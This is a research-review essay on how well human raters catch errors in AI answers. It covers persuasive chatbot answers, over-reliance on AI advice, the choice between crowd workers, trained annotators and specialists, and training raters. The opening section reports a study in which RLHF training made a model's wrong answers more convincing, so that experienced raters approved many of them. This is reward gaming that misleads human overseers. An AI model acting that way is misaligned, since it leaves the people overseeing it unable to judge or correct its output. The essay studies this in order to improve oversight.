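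But the critics didn't repeat the human part of the study, and their objections barely affect its findings. The raters had the full passage, relevant experience and a financial reason to be right, and they still approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers. That result concerns what people accept, whatever made the arguments persuasive. A model could learn to write such arguments in some other way, or someone could ask it to.

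An experiment in the original paper also suggests that the reward mattered. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models only for correct outputs, correctness improved, and the share of wrong outputs that raters approved rose much less. On the question-answering task, raters more often said they were unsure, because the reward had not made the explanations more convincing.

The study had no untrained group, so it can't show that training raters doesn't help, as people sometimes assume. Every rater had relevant experience, did the same warm-up and passed the same screening. The warm-up familiarised raters with the interface and also removed the worst of them. Raters might have approved even more wrong answers if they had been unscreened novices, or far fewer if they had received a month of instruction. Wen and colleagues list the lack of raters with varying ability as a limitation.

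The study limits how much we can expect from a light version of the remedy that Hosking and colleagues proposed. Its raters were still misled, even though they were experienced, screened and paid for accuracy, and had learned what the task was like from ten practice items.

### Warmth, length and a ready answer

Chatbots now tend to be friendly as well as fluent. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested whether friendliness affects what people accept. The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question and was wrong half the time. On the man-eater question, the right answer was a tigress and the wrong one a mosquito. Participants could search the web or use any other source.

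About half of the participants used a neutral chatbot. The others used a warm one, which gave the same content with emojis and emotional language, and opened each answer with "Amazing question!". When the chatbot's answer was wrong, participants had about twice the odds of agreeing with it if the chatbot was warm. Warmth didn't significantly change how many questions people got right, possibly because those who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose one of two other wrong options.

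The estimated effect of warmth was almost the same for wrong and correct answers, although Yazan and colleagues emphasise that it was significant only for wrong ones (p = 0.030, compared with p = 0.057 for correct ones). The simpler reading is that warmth made people somewhat more willing to agree with anything the chatbot wrote. In the terms of the previous section, it changed their criterion more than their sensitivity. The evidence for any effect is modest, since the estimate for all answers together was also not significant.

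Length may have a similar effect. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an earlier study in which longer explanations made people more confident in AI answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. A rater who asks a model to explain its answer may therefore become more confident without judging it more accurately.

Simply having AI advice available can also mislead people. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could decline to answer questions. They almost stopped declining when they had access to AI advice, which was usually wrong. When no money depended on their answers, they answered more questions than people without the advice but got fewer right, so some must have given up correct answers that they knew or could have worked out. They were also more confident. Offering money for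 accuracy didn't significantly weaken the effect of AI advice on their willingness to admit ignorance. Similarly, the bonuses that Wen and colleagues offered didn't keep their raters from being misled.

Raters have to see the model's answer, since their job is to judge it. The risk that it will sway them is probably greatest on difficult items. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, where a human check would be most useful. Seeing the model's two best candidate answers helped people when the model was right, but when it was wrong, they adopted its answer more often than not.

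Seeing the source seems to help people a great deal in catching wrong answers. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos with the help of an AI assistant. In the third and last round, the researchers switched one group to an assistant that gave wrong answers, without telling them. Accuracy fell to about 20% on questions that participants answered without having watched the relevant part of the video, while their confidence stayed about the same. A rater who judges a summary without opening the original document is in much the same position.

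Several of these studies suggest that an auditor who checked only the verdicts raters were unsure of would miss many of their errors. Wen and colleagues' raters approved more wrong answers with complete confidence after the model was trained with RLHF, although the bonus scheme discouraged them from choosing "unsure". *Label Over Logic?* (2026) had people judge comments that contained fallacies, such as a sweeping conclusion from too few cases. The fallacies affected their ratings of the logic, but had much less effect on their confidence in those ratings, and almost none when a comment was labeled as coming from a human or an AI.

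### Whether knowledge protects people

Most of these experiments compared kinds of answers, so they offer little evidence on whether some people resist persuasive answers better than others. But Yazan and colleagues asked participants how well they understood seven terms about AI and chatbots, how much they trusted chatbots in general, and how familiar they were with each question's topic.

People who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. Those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot lost more on its correct answers than they gained on its wrong ones. A change in suspicion, like the one from the hypothetical warning course in the previous section, would produce both results.

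Knowledge of chatbots looked more useful. When the chatbot was wrong, a participant whose knowledge score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the right answer. When the chatbot was right, participants with higher scores did not have significantly lower odds of finding it. This pattern is closer to a gain in sensitivity. Participants with higher scores weren't significantly more likely to consult other sources, so Yazan and colleagues suggest that they were better at weighing what they found.

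This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to teach raters how chatbots fail, but it is a correlation. People who know the vocabulary of AI may also be more careful readers or better at quizzes, and the experiment didn't train them. The estimate was also smaller, and not quite significant, when the researchers pooled right and wrong answers. Their analysis treats warmth and chatbot knowledge as separate influences, so it doesn't show whether knowledgeable participants were less swayed by the friendly tone.

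When the chatbot was wrong, however, people who considered themselves more familiar with the topic were more likely to agree with it and less likely to find the right answer. They may have known just enough for a wrong answer to sound right. For instance, the chatbot answered a question about forest area per head with French Guiana, which is wrong only because it is a territory, not a country. But participants rated their familiarity after answering, so a plausible answer may have made the topic feel familiar. Either way, feeling familiar with a subject is different from being qualified in it, so a rating operation that assigns work by asking people what they know about should test them first.

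## Choosing between crowd workers, trained annotators and specialists

A rating operation can recruit crowd workers through an online platform, select and train its own raters, or hire specialists such as physicians and translators. Specialists cost much more. For the adjudication described earlier, Cecil and Freedman paid general practitioners $130 an hour and fact-checkers about $30. It is hard to tell whether specialists catch enough extra errors to justify the price, because studies that compare them with cheaper raters usually also give the specialists more time or different instructions, or let them decide what counts as an error.

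### Three groups of translation raters

A mistranslation can read well, so a rater who doesn't compare it closely with the original may miss it. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) compared how many errors three groups of raters marked in Russian translations of English texts. The texts came from the Conference on Machine Translation's 2024 contest between translation systems. Each segment, roughly a paragraph, had one human translation and seven by leading machine systems.

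The campaign's own raters had used Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which they highlighted each faulty stretch of text, marked it as a major or minor error, and scored the whole translation from 0 to 100. Popov and colleagues had in-house raters use the same method, with some added examples of English-to-Russian errors. These raters were native Russian speakers with advanced English, but they needed no degree or experience in translation.

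The last group was 13 professional translators, who had passed an editing test and an interview. They used RATE, a method the researchers had designed. They recorded each error's type and its severity from 1 to 5, and scored accuracy and fluency separately. They earned twice the in-house raters' hourly wage and worked without time pressure.

| | Campaign raters (ESA) | In-house raters (ESA) | Translators (RATE) |
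|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per translated segment | 34 seconds | 2.46 minutes | 6.31 minutes |
| Errors marked per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Major errors | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Minor errors | 0.43 | 1.66 | 2.59 |

(The translators' other 0.33 errors had the lowest severity, which counts as neither major nor minor.)

Popov and colleagues conclude that the choice of raters may matter even more than the method. But the groups differed in time spent as well as skill. The campaign raters marked about 1.1 errors per minute, the in-house raters 1.4 and the translators 0.7. These rates are rough, since they divide average errors by median times, but they suggest that time could explain most of the gap in errors marked between the campaign and in-house raters. At the same pace, the campaign raters would have marked about 2.8 errors in 2.46 minutes, though they might have slowed down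 because the easiest errors probably come first. Time also depends partly on skill, since a rater who notices more errors needs longer to mark them.

The campaign raters may not even have been less qualified. Popov and colleagues write that their in-house raters had to meet stricter requirements, but *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), which used ratings from the same campaign, describes the campaign's raters as professional translators. If so, translators working in a hurry marked a fifth as many errors as non-translators who took their time.

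The instructions differed too. Only the translators used RATE, which has a category for awkward style and a level for negligible faults, and having these options encourages raters to report both. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that ideally the same people would have tried every method, but the team could not afford this.

An earlier study, *Error Span Annotation* (2024), which introduced ESA, gave two groups the same instructions. Translators marked more than twice as many errors as experienced raters did. The researchers also repeated an official evaluation that had used an older, more elaborate method. The official raters had marked seven times as many errors per segment as theirs did, which the researchers attributed mainly to the difference in people. So the choice of people matters, but groups can differ in patience and working conditions as well as in knowledge.

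### More flags and more true errors

These counts don't measure how many of the marked errors were real, because Popov and colleagues had no reference labels. They say that the quality of such ratings can't be measured objectively. The translators marked 4.66 errors per segment, of which 3.00 concerned fluency, grammar, style and similar matters rather than facts, and 1.56 concerned meaning. The lowest severity level explicitly includes faults that some translators would not consider mistakes.

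The translators and in-house raters only partly agreed on where the errors were. The translators marked 65% of what the in-house raters marked, and the in-house raters marked 52% of what the translators marked. The rest could be errors that one group missed or false alarms by the other. When two in-house raters judged the same segment, their marks overlapped by 59%, so the two groups differed from each other about as much as two in-house raters did.

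The 90% figure for the share of campaign raters' marks that the translators confirmed is too high, because the calculation gives a segment 100% if the campaign rater marked nothing in it. That must have happened often, with an average of only 0.65 errors per segment.

Similar totals also don't show that two raters are interchangeable, because the raters may have marked different errors. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), one person marked 176 errors in a set of summaries and another marked 154. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical marks), their agreement was 0.34, or 0.20 if they also had to choose the same type of error.

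Some evidence suggests that the extra marks in the RATE study were not random. The campaign raters' overall scores separated the eight translation sources into only two statistically distinct groups, while the in-house raters' scores separated them into six and the translators' into seven. Random marks would have made the sources harder to tell apart. But the translators had all had the same training, and a shared dislike of certain phrasings would also separate the sources consistently. An auditor who wants to know whether extra flags are worth paying for should have someone else check a sample without being told who made the flags.

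### Checking crowd workers' verdicts

Kasner and colleagues ran a check of this kind. Crowd workers had looked for errors in short texts that language models had written from data, such as weather forecasts and phone descriptions. They could compare each statement with the data, had passed a qualifying task, and spent about two minutes on each text. Authors of the paper then judged 108 of the errors they had marked:

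- 49 were correct, or 45%
- 4 were partly correct
- 17 had the wrong category
- 31 were incorrect
- 7 were impossible to decide

The 45% figure understates how well the crowd workers noticed errors. If the marks in the wrong category did point to real problems, about 65% of the marks identified something at least partly wrong. Still, 29% were false, which would add a lot of noise to training data. Only one author judged each mark, so some of these judgments may also be wrong.

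This sample contains only what the crowd workers marked, so it can't show how many errors they missed. Kasner and colleagues also judged errors that language models had marked. The ones they accepted as correct overlapped by only 51% with the human raters' marks, even ignoring categories, which suggests that the human raters missed many real errors.

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) tested crowd workers on planted errors when GPT-4 was the leading model. GPT-4 wrote 12 answers to each of 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. Some answers were correct, while others contained factual errors, bad spelling or bad grammar. Each kind had versions of about 100 and 50 words. The researchers checked the answers and edited them where GPT-4 had not followed instructions.

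For the crowd, they recruited 377 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk with at least 5,000 completed tasks and a success rate of 99%. Their 20 "experts" had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. They were not specialists in any subject, and the questions didn't call for any. Everyone compared answers in pairs, with ties allowed, and the researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess. If one answer has a rating d points higher than another, its expected score is:

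1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The table shows expected scores for the correct answer, converted from the published ratings of the longer answers. A win counts as 1 and a tie as one half, so 50% means raters show no preference.

| Correct answer against one with... | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 52% | 54% |
| Several minor factual errors | 58% | 69% |
| Several major factual errors | 59% | 83% |

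Wu and Aji also asked some raters to judge accuracy separately. Crowd workers' judgments produced Elo ratings of 963 for short correct answers and 955 for short answers with several major errors. That gap gives the correct answers an expected score of 51% in a direct comparison, where 50% would mean no preference. The expected score from the experts' judgments was 81%.

These experts clearly did better, but perhaps only because they paid more attention. One answer with major errors recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day to reduce stress, which people without expertise could also question. Minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers, and the experts hardly penalised an answer for having one. When they judged accuracy alone, the correct answer's expected score against one with a single minor error rose only to 63%. They spent about two minutes on each comparison, which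 left little time to look anything up. The expert figures are also imprecise, because there were only 200 comparisons for 66 possible pairings of answer types, or about three per pairing.

A platform's "expert" label may not identify better raters. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) had people decide whether "they" in a text referred to one person or several. Crowd workers who had declared expertise in the English language were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who had not. Local student raters reached 80.8%, although English was their second language and the crowd workers' first. The researchers suspect the platform hadn't made clear that "expertise" meant expertise in linguistics. A short test on outputs with known errors would have been a better guide to the workers' skill than their declarations.

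### When experts write the answer key

Many comparisons use experts' verdicts as the reference labels, so no other group can outscore the experts. Suppose that a set of answers contains 100 errors, that experts catch 60 of them, and that crowd workers catch 50, including 35 that the experts also caught. The true hit rates are 60% and 50%, a gap of 10 points. If the experts' verdicts are the reference, the experts score 100% by definition and the crowd workers score 35 out of 60, or 58%, which widens the gap to 42 points. The other 15 errors that the crowd workers caught count as false alarms.

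Scoring a second expert against the first avoids the automatic 100%, but two physicians with the same training may still share a mistaken belief or skip the same kind of detail. Each will then confirm the other's error.

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers gave replies higher average ratings than experts did on 18 of 21 measures of empathy. The crowd workers seem to have judged what the writer intended, while the experts applied formal frameworks to what the writer had written, so the higher ratings may not be the distortion the researchers take them for. If a developer wants to know whether ordinary users will find a reply kind, the experts may be the wrong reference. Factual errors are different because they are errors whatever readers think of them, but expert ratings help only if the experts have found the errors.

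Cecil and Freedman examined MedExpert, a set of chatbot answers that experts had checked for errors. Their AI judge flagged 65 passages that the original raters had left unmarked, and new medical experts agreed with it on 51 of them. The new experts could see the AI's objections and used a broader definition of an error, so the original raters had not necessarily overlooked all 51.

*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) describes a similar problem with summaries. The researchers served as the expert raters. They reviewed errors suggested by a language model and found inconsistencies in 128 of 500 summaries that an earlier dataset had labelled consistent, but their new labels also depend on one group's judgement. Even in translation, where expert raters are the norm, *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) found that ratings improved when experts reviewed an earlier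 set of marks.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares how well groups agree, without treating any group as correct. Crowd workers agreed less with the study's other human coders than those coders did with one another. This method removes the circularity, but it doesn't measure accuracy, since careful raters who noticed what everyone else had missed would also agree less with the others.

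Reference labels are better when they don't depend on the judgement of anyone being tested. Wu and Aji got such labels by planting the errors themselves, and code can be checked by running tests. Another option is to collect every passage that any rater flagged, add a random sample of passages that nobody flagged, and have people from outside all the groups judge them all without seeing the raters' answers. These judges should also look up sources, since medical experts and fact-checkers can disagree about the same passage.

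### Medical claims and code

Studies of medical answers appear to contradict each other. *MedHalu* (2024) found that medical experts were better than laypeople at detecting false content in answers to health questions. The experts scored 0.70 and the laypeople 0.57 on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed errors and false alarms. In Cecil and Freedman's study, the medical professionals caught the fewest errors. Other medical experts confirmed 80% of the professionals' flags, compared with 90% of the AI researchers' flags.

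Both results can be true, because Cecil and Freedman's non-specialists had to look for sources, and nothing suggests that MedHalu's laypeople did. Raters with medical knowledge may well do better than raters without it, yet still do worse than non-specialists who search for sources. Even the general practitioners who adjudicated disputed passages one at a time said in 12% of their judgements that they would need to do some research first. An operation that hires specialists should probably require them to cite sources too.

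Researchers have rarely compared experienced and inexperienced programmers directly on catching errors in AI-written code. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025) cites earlier work in which people with more schooling and work experience understood code better. Better understanding should help programmers catch subtle bugs, but a programmer can understand every line of the leap-year function and still not think to test the year 2100.

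*Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) compared programmers who debugged with and without a language model. Novices solved more tasks with the model, while experienced programmers solved somewhat more without it. Programmers who knew the particular language very well seemed to benefit most from the model, and the researchers conjecture that they were better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. But the experiment counted solved tasks, which a programmer could solve while ignoring the model, so it did not measure how often programmers caught bad suggestions.

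Planted bugs would provide an independent reference, but they may be too easy. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), students fixed planted bugs on the first attempt far more often than bugs the AI had made itself. In one comparison, they fixed 90% of the planted bugs on the first attempt. The planted bugs left the program nearly correct, while the AI's own bugs more often came from misunderstanding what the program was supposed to do. A hiring test made only of small planted bugs would therefore reward people who find typos, but it would be a poor measure of whether they would notice that a program solves the wrong problem.

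### Experts who see the error and leave it

Specialists can also go along with a wrong verdict when they have everything they need to correct it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a checklist that marked each of its five elements as correct or incorrect. The fair score was 8 out of 10 for students with four correct elements and 2 out of 10 for those with one. The teachers also saw a suggested score of 5, which was three points too harsh in the first case and three too lenient in the second. The researchers randomly told them that either a colleague or an AI had suggested it, then measured how far each teacher's own score was from the fair one.

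| Suggested score | Average distance, "colleague" | Average distance, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

For harsh scores, the remaining gap was 22% larger with the AI label after adjusting for teachers' characteristics, subject and county, and about 14% larger without adjustment. For lenient scores, the label made no significant difference.

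In every condition, the teachers' scores were on average 1.4 to 1.9 points away from the fair score, even though they could work it out by counting ticks. The size of this gap is arguably more striking than the effect of the label. Some of it may have been deliberate, since teachers commented that they consider illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances when grading. But a rater who brings professional habits like these to a task with a fixed rule will give wrong answers by that rule, even if the reasons are good.

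These teachers had worked for about 20 years on average, and the effect of the AI label didn't vary significantly with experience. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. A Monash University statement, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, describes younger, more educated and more tech-confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. That claim goes beyond the experiment, whose subgroup results show how much the label changed each group's scores, not which group's scores were worst. The estimates for some groups also overlap, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution in comparing them.

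The study included only teachers, so it can't show whether other people would have done better or worse. DHInsights, a trade publication, reports that doctors were no better at noticing an AI's classification errors than laypeople had been in an earlier study. The result for teachers applies most directly to raters who review an AI judge's scores. A rater who compares two chatbot answers already knows that both came from an AI, so an AI label is less likely to change the verdict.

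How closely raters' expertise matches the material may affect how readily they defer to an AI. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) asked experts to review cases where they and an AI judge had disagreed about whether a research report was relevant to the question. They could keep their own verdict, switch to the AI's, or accept the AI's as a reasonable alternative. Experts in the exact subject and in a neighbouring one both kept their own verdict only 15–17% of the time, but those from the neighbouring field switched to the AI's significantly more often. Some of them may have been right to switch. An operation that sends cardiology answers to any available doctor should still expect those doctors to challenge plausible mistakes less often than cardiologists would.

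### Which raters for which errors

The RATE study makes a good case for using careful bilingual raters who are not translators to find errors of meaning in a translation. These raters marked nearly as many major errors per segment as the professionals, 1.68 compared with 1.74. The professionals took 2.6 times as long at twice the hourly wage, so each segment cost about five times as much. For less than 60% of the professionals' price, an operation could have three in-house raters judge every segment separately. Because any two of them overlap by only 59%, the second and third would probably find real errors that the first missed, but also raise false alarms. A translator could then settle the disputed errors. The professionals are a better choice when fluency matters, or when the operation needs people who can explain why a phrase is wrong.

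Willingness to search matters more than a degree for checking dates, names, figures and citations. Trained fact-checkers with enough time are the sensible first choice for this work, and at $30 an hour they cost less than a quarter of what a physician does. Specialists are worth their price for claims that no single source can settle, such as whether a drug's risks outweigh its benefits for a particular patient. They should work within their own field and cite sources like other raters.

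Catching subtle bugs requires raters who can read code and devise unusual inputs. Years of programming experience don't reliably predict those skills, so testing candidates on bugs that AI models have produced is safer than choosing them by CV. An organization could use the same test to check whether experienced programmers perform well enough to justify their higher fees.

Crowd workers suit questions about how ordinary readers react to an answer, such as whether they find it clear or kind. They may also catch blatant factual errors if they are tested first and paid for enough time, but Wu and Aji's results are a reason not to assume they will.

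Choosing raters is hardest for persuasive but false arguments, because none of these comparisons tests such arguments separately. Subject knowledge should help a rater notice what an argument leaves out. A transport planner who read that a new bus lane had cut journey times, for example, would probably ask whether the schools were closed at the time. But Wen and colleagues' raters included teachers, writers and editors, who work with arguments for a living, and they still approved most of the RLHF-trained model's wrong answers. Until someone tests specialists on such arguments in their own field, an operation has little basis for paying extra for specialists to catch this kind of error.

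## Training raters to find errors

Rather than hire different people, a rating operation can train the ones it has. Courses differ mainly in what they teach:

- Facts about AI: how language models produce text and why they make mistakes
- Distrust: a general warning to be sceptical of what a model writes
- A checking procedure: steps to take with each answer before accepting it
- Practice with feedback: judging examples and then learning which judgements were right

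Many courses combine several kinds of training, such as facts, warnings, procedures and practice. Facts and warnings may only make raters more suspicious, while a procedure or practice could help them tell wrong answers from correct ones. Most experiments have trained students, physicians or online volunteers to use AI advice. Paid raters judge AI answers, so the results only partly apply to them.

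### Facts about AI

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short lesson with 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. About half, chosen at random, read a text that explained how ChatGPT works, where it goes wrong and how to use it well, with screenshots of its mistakes. They took 4.3 minutes on average. The others read only a general introduction to ChatGPT.

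Everyone then solved eight maths puzzles written for seventh and eighth graders, each with a real ChatGPT answer beside it. Four of the answers were wrong. Students could accept ChatGPT's answer or choose another. Altogether, they accepted 52.1% of the wrong answers.

| | Full text (19 students) | Introduction only (17 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Correct answers rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |

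The drop in wrong answers accepted could easily be due to chance, but the rise in correct answers rejected was statistically significant. If each rejection counts as a flag, d′ was 0.37 for students who read the full text and 0.73 for the others. The text seems to have made its readers more suspicious without making them better at spotting mistakes. Their lower d′ may be due to chance, since the sample was very small. The researchers also excluded five students who had spent less than 30 seconds on the full text, so the final groups weren't purely random.

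Readers of the full text reported learning more about how ChatGPT works, but not significantly more about its limits. Puppart and Aru suggest that the students may already have known the limits. Raters probably have even less to learn from such a text, because their job is to find a model's mistakes. Unlike raters, students who rejected an answer still had to solve the puzzle, and their only reward was a chance to win a book voucher.

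Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which brief written guidance did reduce over-reliance. In one of them, a five-minute text made people less likely to accept wrong AI advice and less likely to reject correct advice. But both experiments used other kinds of AI system, which people may trust differently from a chatbot.

A more elaborate lesson made people harder to persuade. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, randomly assigned 274 US adults to an interactive tutorial or a video on the history of AI. In the tutorial, people played the part of a language model in training, and at one stage picked the response that a reward model would score highest. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them to donate to charity, give money for no particular cause, or book a certain hotel. The tutorial lowered the odds of giving in by 42%, though the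 true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 65%.

This experiment had no right answers, so it can't show whether people got better at recognising false claims. People who took the tutorial were also less likely to donate to charity, though being persuaded to do so wasn't a mistake. Among those who gave money, people who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity and less to the chatbot that had no cause. Fan and colleagues interpret this as discernment, but the groups were small.

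### Telling people to be suspicious

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested a call for distrust on its own. Some of their 131 participants sorted geometric shapes by rules they had to work out, and others sorted pictures into real photographs and AI-generated ones. They first worked alone, and in a later session they saw advice that the researchers had made up but presented as an AI's. About 90% of the advice was correct at first, and this share fell in steps to 45% before returning to 90%.

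All participants read that the AI was good at the task but made some errors. The researchers also told a randomly chosen group that human intuition is a useful guide to such errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice. This group accepted 44.2% of the wrong advice and 85.1% of the correct advice, compared with 46.0% and 85.9% in the other group. Their d′, a measure of how well they distinguished correct from wrong advice, was 1.19 with these instructions and 1.17 without them, which is practically no difference.

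Peters and Scharlau's own analysis compared how well each person sorted the images with and without advice. Compared with the uncautioned group, the cautioned group gained slightly less from correct advice and lost about as much from wrong advice. The results favoured the caution in only one of the four versions of the experiment. Participants noticed the decline in the quality of the advice anyway. According to TRR 318, Peters and Scharlau's research programme, trust fell as the advice got worse and didn't fully recover when it improved.

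Suspicious participants in this image task could do little except look again, while suspicious raters can look up a date or run a program. A warning might therefore have more effect on raters if it prompts them to check a source. But a warning that applies equally to every answer doesn't help them choose which of thirty claims to check.

A warning about AI errors may keep people from adopting the errors, even when it does little to help them catch the errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified images by their share of dark and light cells, with help from a simulated AI that was wrong about one type of image. On that type, people who had read a warning made mistakes 32% of the time, compared with 35% for people who hadn't. After the AI was removed, the rates were 15% and 24%. Raters who read a model's answers all day could also adopt its errors.

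### Teaching a checking procedure

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from teaching pupils what to do. The study included 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. The workshop covered some facts about how language models work and fail, but the pupils also discussed typical faults in AI answers. In small groups, they practised predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, trying it, judging the result, and revising the prompt or asking a further question if necessary.

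Two days later, the pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems. The researchers suggested a prompt for each. Half of these prompts left out important information, so the chatbot was likely to give a generic or incomplete answer.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
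| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The biggest difference was in follow-up questions. Workshop pupils weren't significantly better at telling good prompts from poor ones (d′ was 0.53, compared with 0.28), and Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly taught pupils to act when they noticed a problem. That would help raters too, since even experts who spot an error often leave their verdict unchanged.

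The paper also reports that workshop pupils judged the chatbot's answers more accurately, which is the result closest to rating. But the researchers didn't collect the conversations, to protect the pupils' privacy, so they couldn't check each verdict against the answer. They used the type of prompt, good or poor, as a stand-in for the quality of the answer, and workshop pupils' verdicts depended more on the type of prompt. The analysis covered only prompts that pupils had accepted, and workshop pupils had accepted fewer of the poor ones, so the two groups weren't judging equivalent sets of answers.

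A bigger problem is that the researchers assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, and nobody tested the pupils' science ability beforehand. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test session. The researchers also analysed pupils as if they were independent of one another, although classmates share teachers and lessons. The workshop may well have caused the modest gain in scores, but a difference between the classes could also have produced it.

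An incomplete answer to a vague prompt is also quite different from a confident error. Clerc and colleagues didn't teach pupils to verify facts with outside sources, and they didn't measure whether pupils did so.

### Physicians with 20 hours of training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) studied people with far more training. All 44 participants were physicians registered in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course. It covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's output, so it included some instruction in checking as well as facts. FindATrial's *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis* lists hands-on practice among the trial's entry requirements.

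Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary references. The researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the physicians. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

Physicians who received only error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The physicians' preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other group.

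The trial can't show whether the 20-hour course helped, because the researchers randomised the errors and every physician had taken the course. Physicians without it might have scored 60% with the same flawed recommendations, or they might also have scored 73%. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gives its aim as measuring automation bias, and the results show that physicians can still be vulnerable to it after 20 hours of training. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomised a behavioural nudge among 72 physicians who had all had AI training, so it can't measure the effect of training either.

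The gap between the two groups may also overstate how much the errors misled physicians. No group worked without AI, so some of the gap could come from correct recommendations helping the error-free group. A physician who recognised a flawed recommendation and ignored it would still have missed that help. However, only three of the six cases in the flawed group contained errors. If the averages cover all six, the loss on those three was probably about twice the overall gap.

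These physicians resemble specialist raters more closely than schoolchildren do, because they had limited time and were looking at plausible mistakes in their own profession. But they had about 12 minutes per case, far longer than many raters spend on an answer. They could also ignore the AI, and they were diagnosing patients instead of looking for faults in a recommendation.

### Checking claims against outside sources

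To catch factual errors, raters may benefit most from learning how to look things up. Professional fact-checkers use lateral reading, in which they leave a web page to check other sources instead of studying the page itself. *Reliability Criteria for News Websites* (2024) describes research in which this helped fact-checkers make better decisions in less time. It also describes a field study across a school district in which lessons in lateral reading significantly improved high school students' judgements of online content.

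Rani et al. (2026), in *Althea*, mention SIFT, a version of lateral reading taught in four steps: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims to their original context. They also cite evidence that people lose the benefits of information-literacy lessons without reinforcement, so a rating operation should probably plan refresher sessions.

Raters would need to adapt the method. A reader can often dismiss a website after finding out who runs it, but a rater has to check a chatbot's claims one by one because an answer may mix correct and incorrect ones. No published trial appears to have tested whether teaching source checking to a random group of raters helps them catch more errors in AI answers. The school results make it plausible that such training would help, but they concern a different task.

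Telling raters to search more may not be enough. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025) studied people answering questions with web search and a chatbot. It found no evidence that those who verified more thoroughly were more likely to answer correctly, particularly on the harder questions.

Written guidance brought no overall improvement in an experiment by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), reported in *Confirmation bias*. Participants judged long answers by GPT-4 and could research them online. One group also received guidance, written by GPT-4, on how to investigate the claims in those answers. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Participants didn't practice using the guidance, so the result doesn't rule out that a proper course would help.

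Raters may miss errors partly because of how they word their searches. A rater who searches for "Suez Canal opened 17 November 1867" will find pages that confirm the canal, the day and the ceremony, and may not notice that they give a different year. Searching for "when did the Suez Canal open" makes the rater look for the year. Raters could learn in a few minutes to search for the question instead of the claim, though nobody seems to have measured how many errors this would catch.

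### Practice with feedback

People can learn something quite different from feedback than a trainer intends. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) randomly varied whether students received feedback in an experiment with 420 participants. The students first answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then received an AI's advice on five of them.

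On the first four questions, the AI always argued for the correct answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. Students in the feedback groups learned the correct answer after each question. For the fifth, the researchers chose a question that the student had originally got right with great confidence (95% on average), and the AI always argued for a wrong answer. The table shows how often students who discussed the questions with the AI switched to the wrong answer.

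| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

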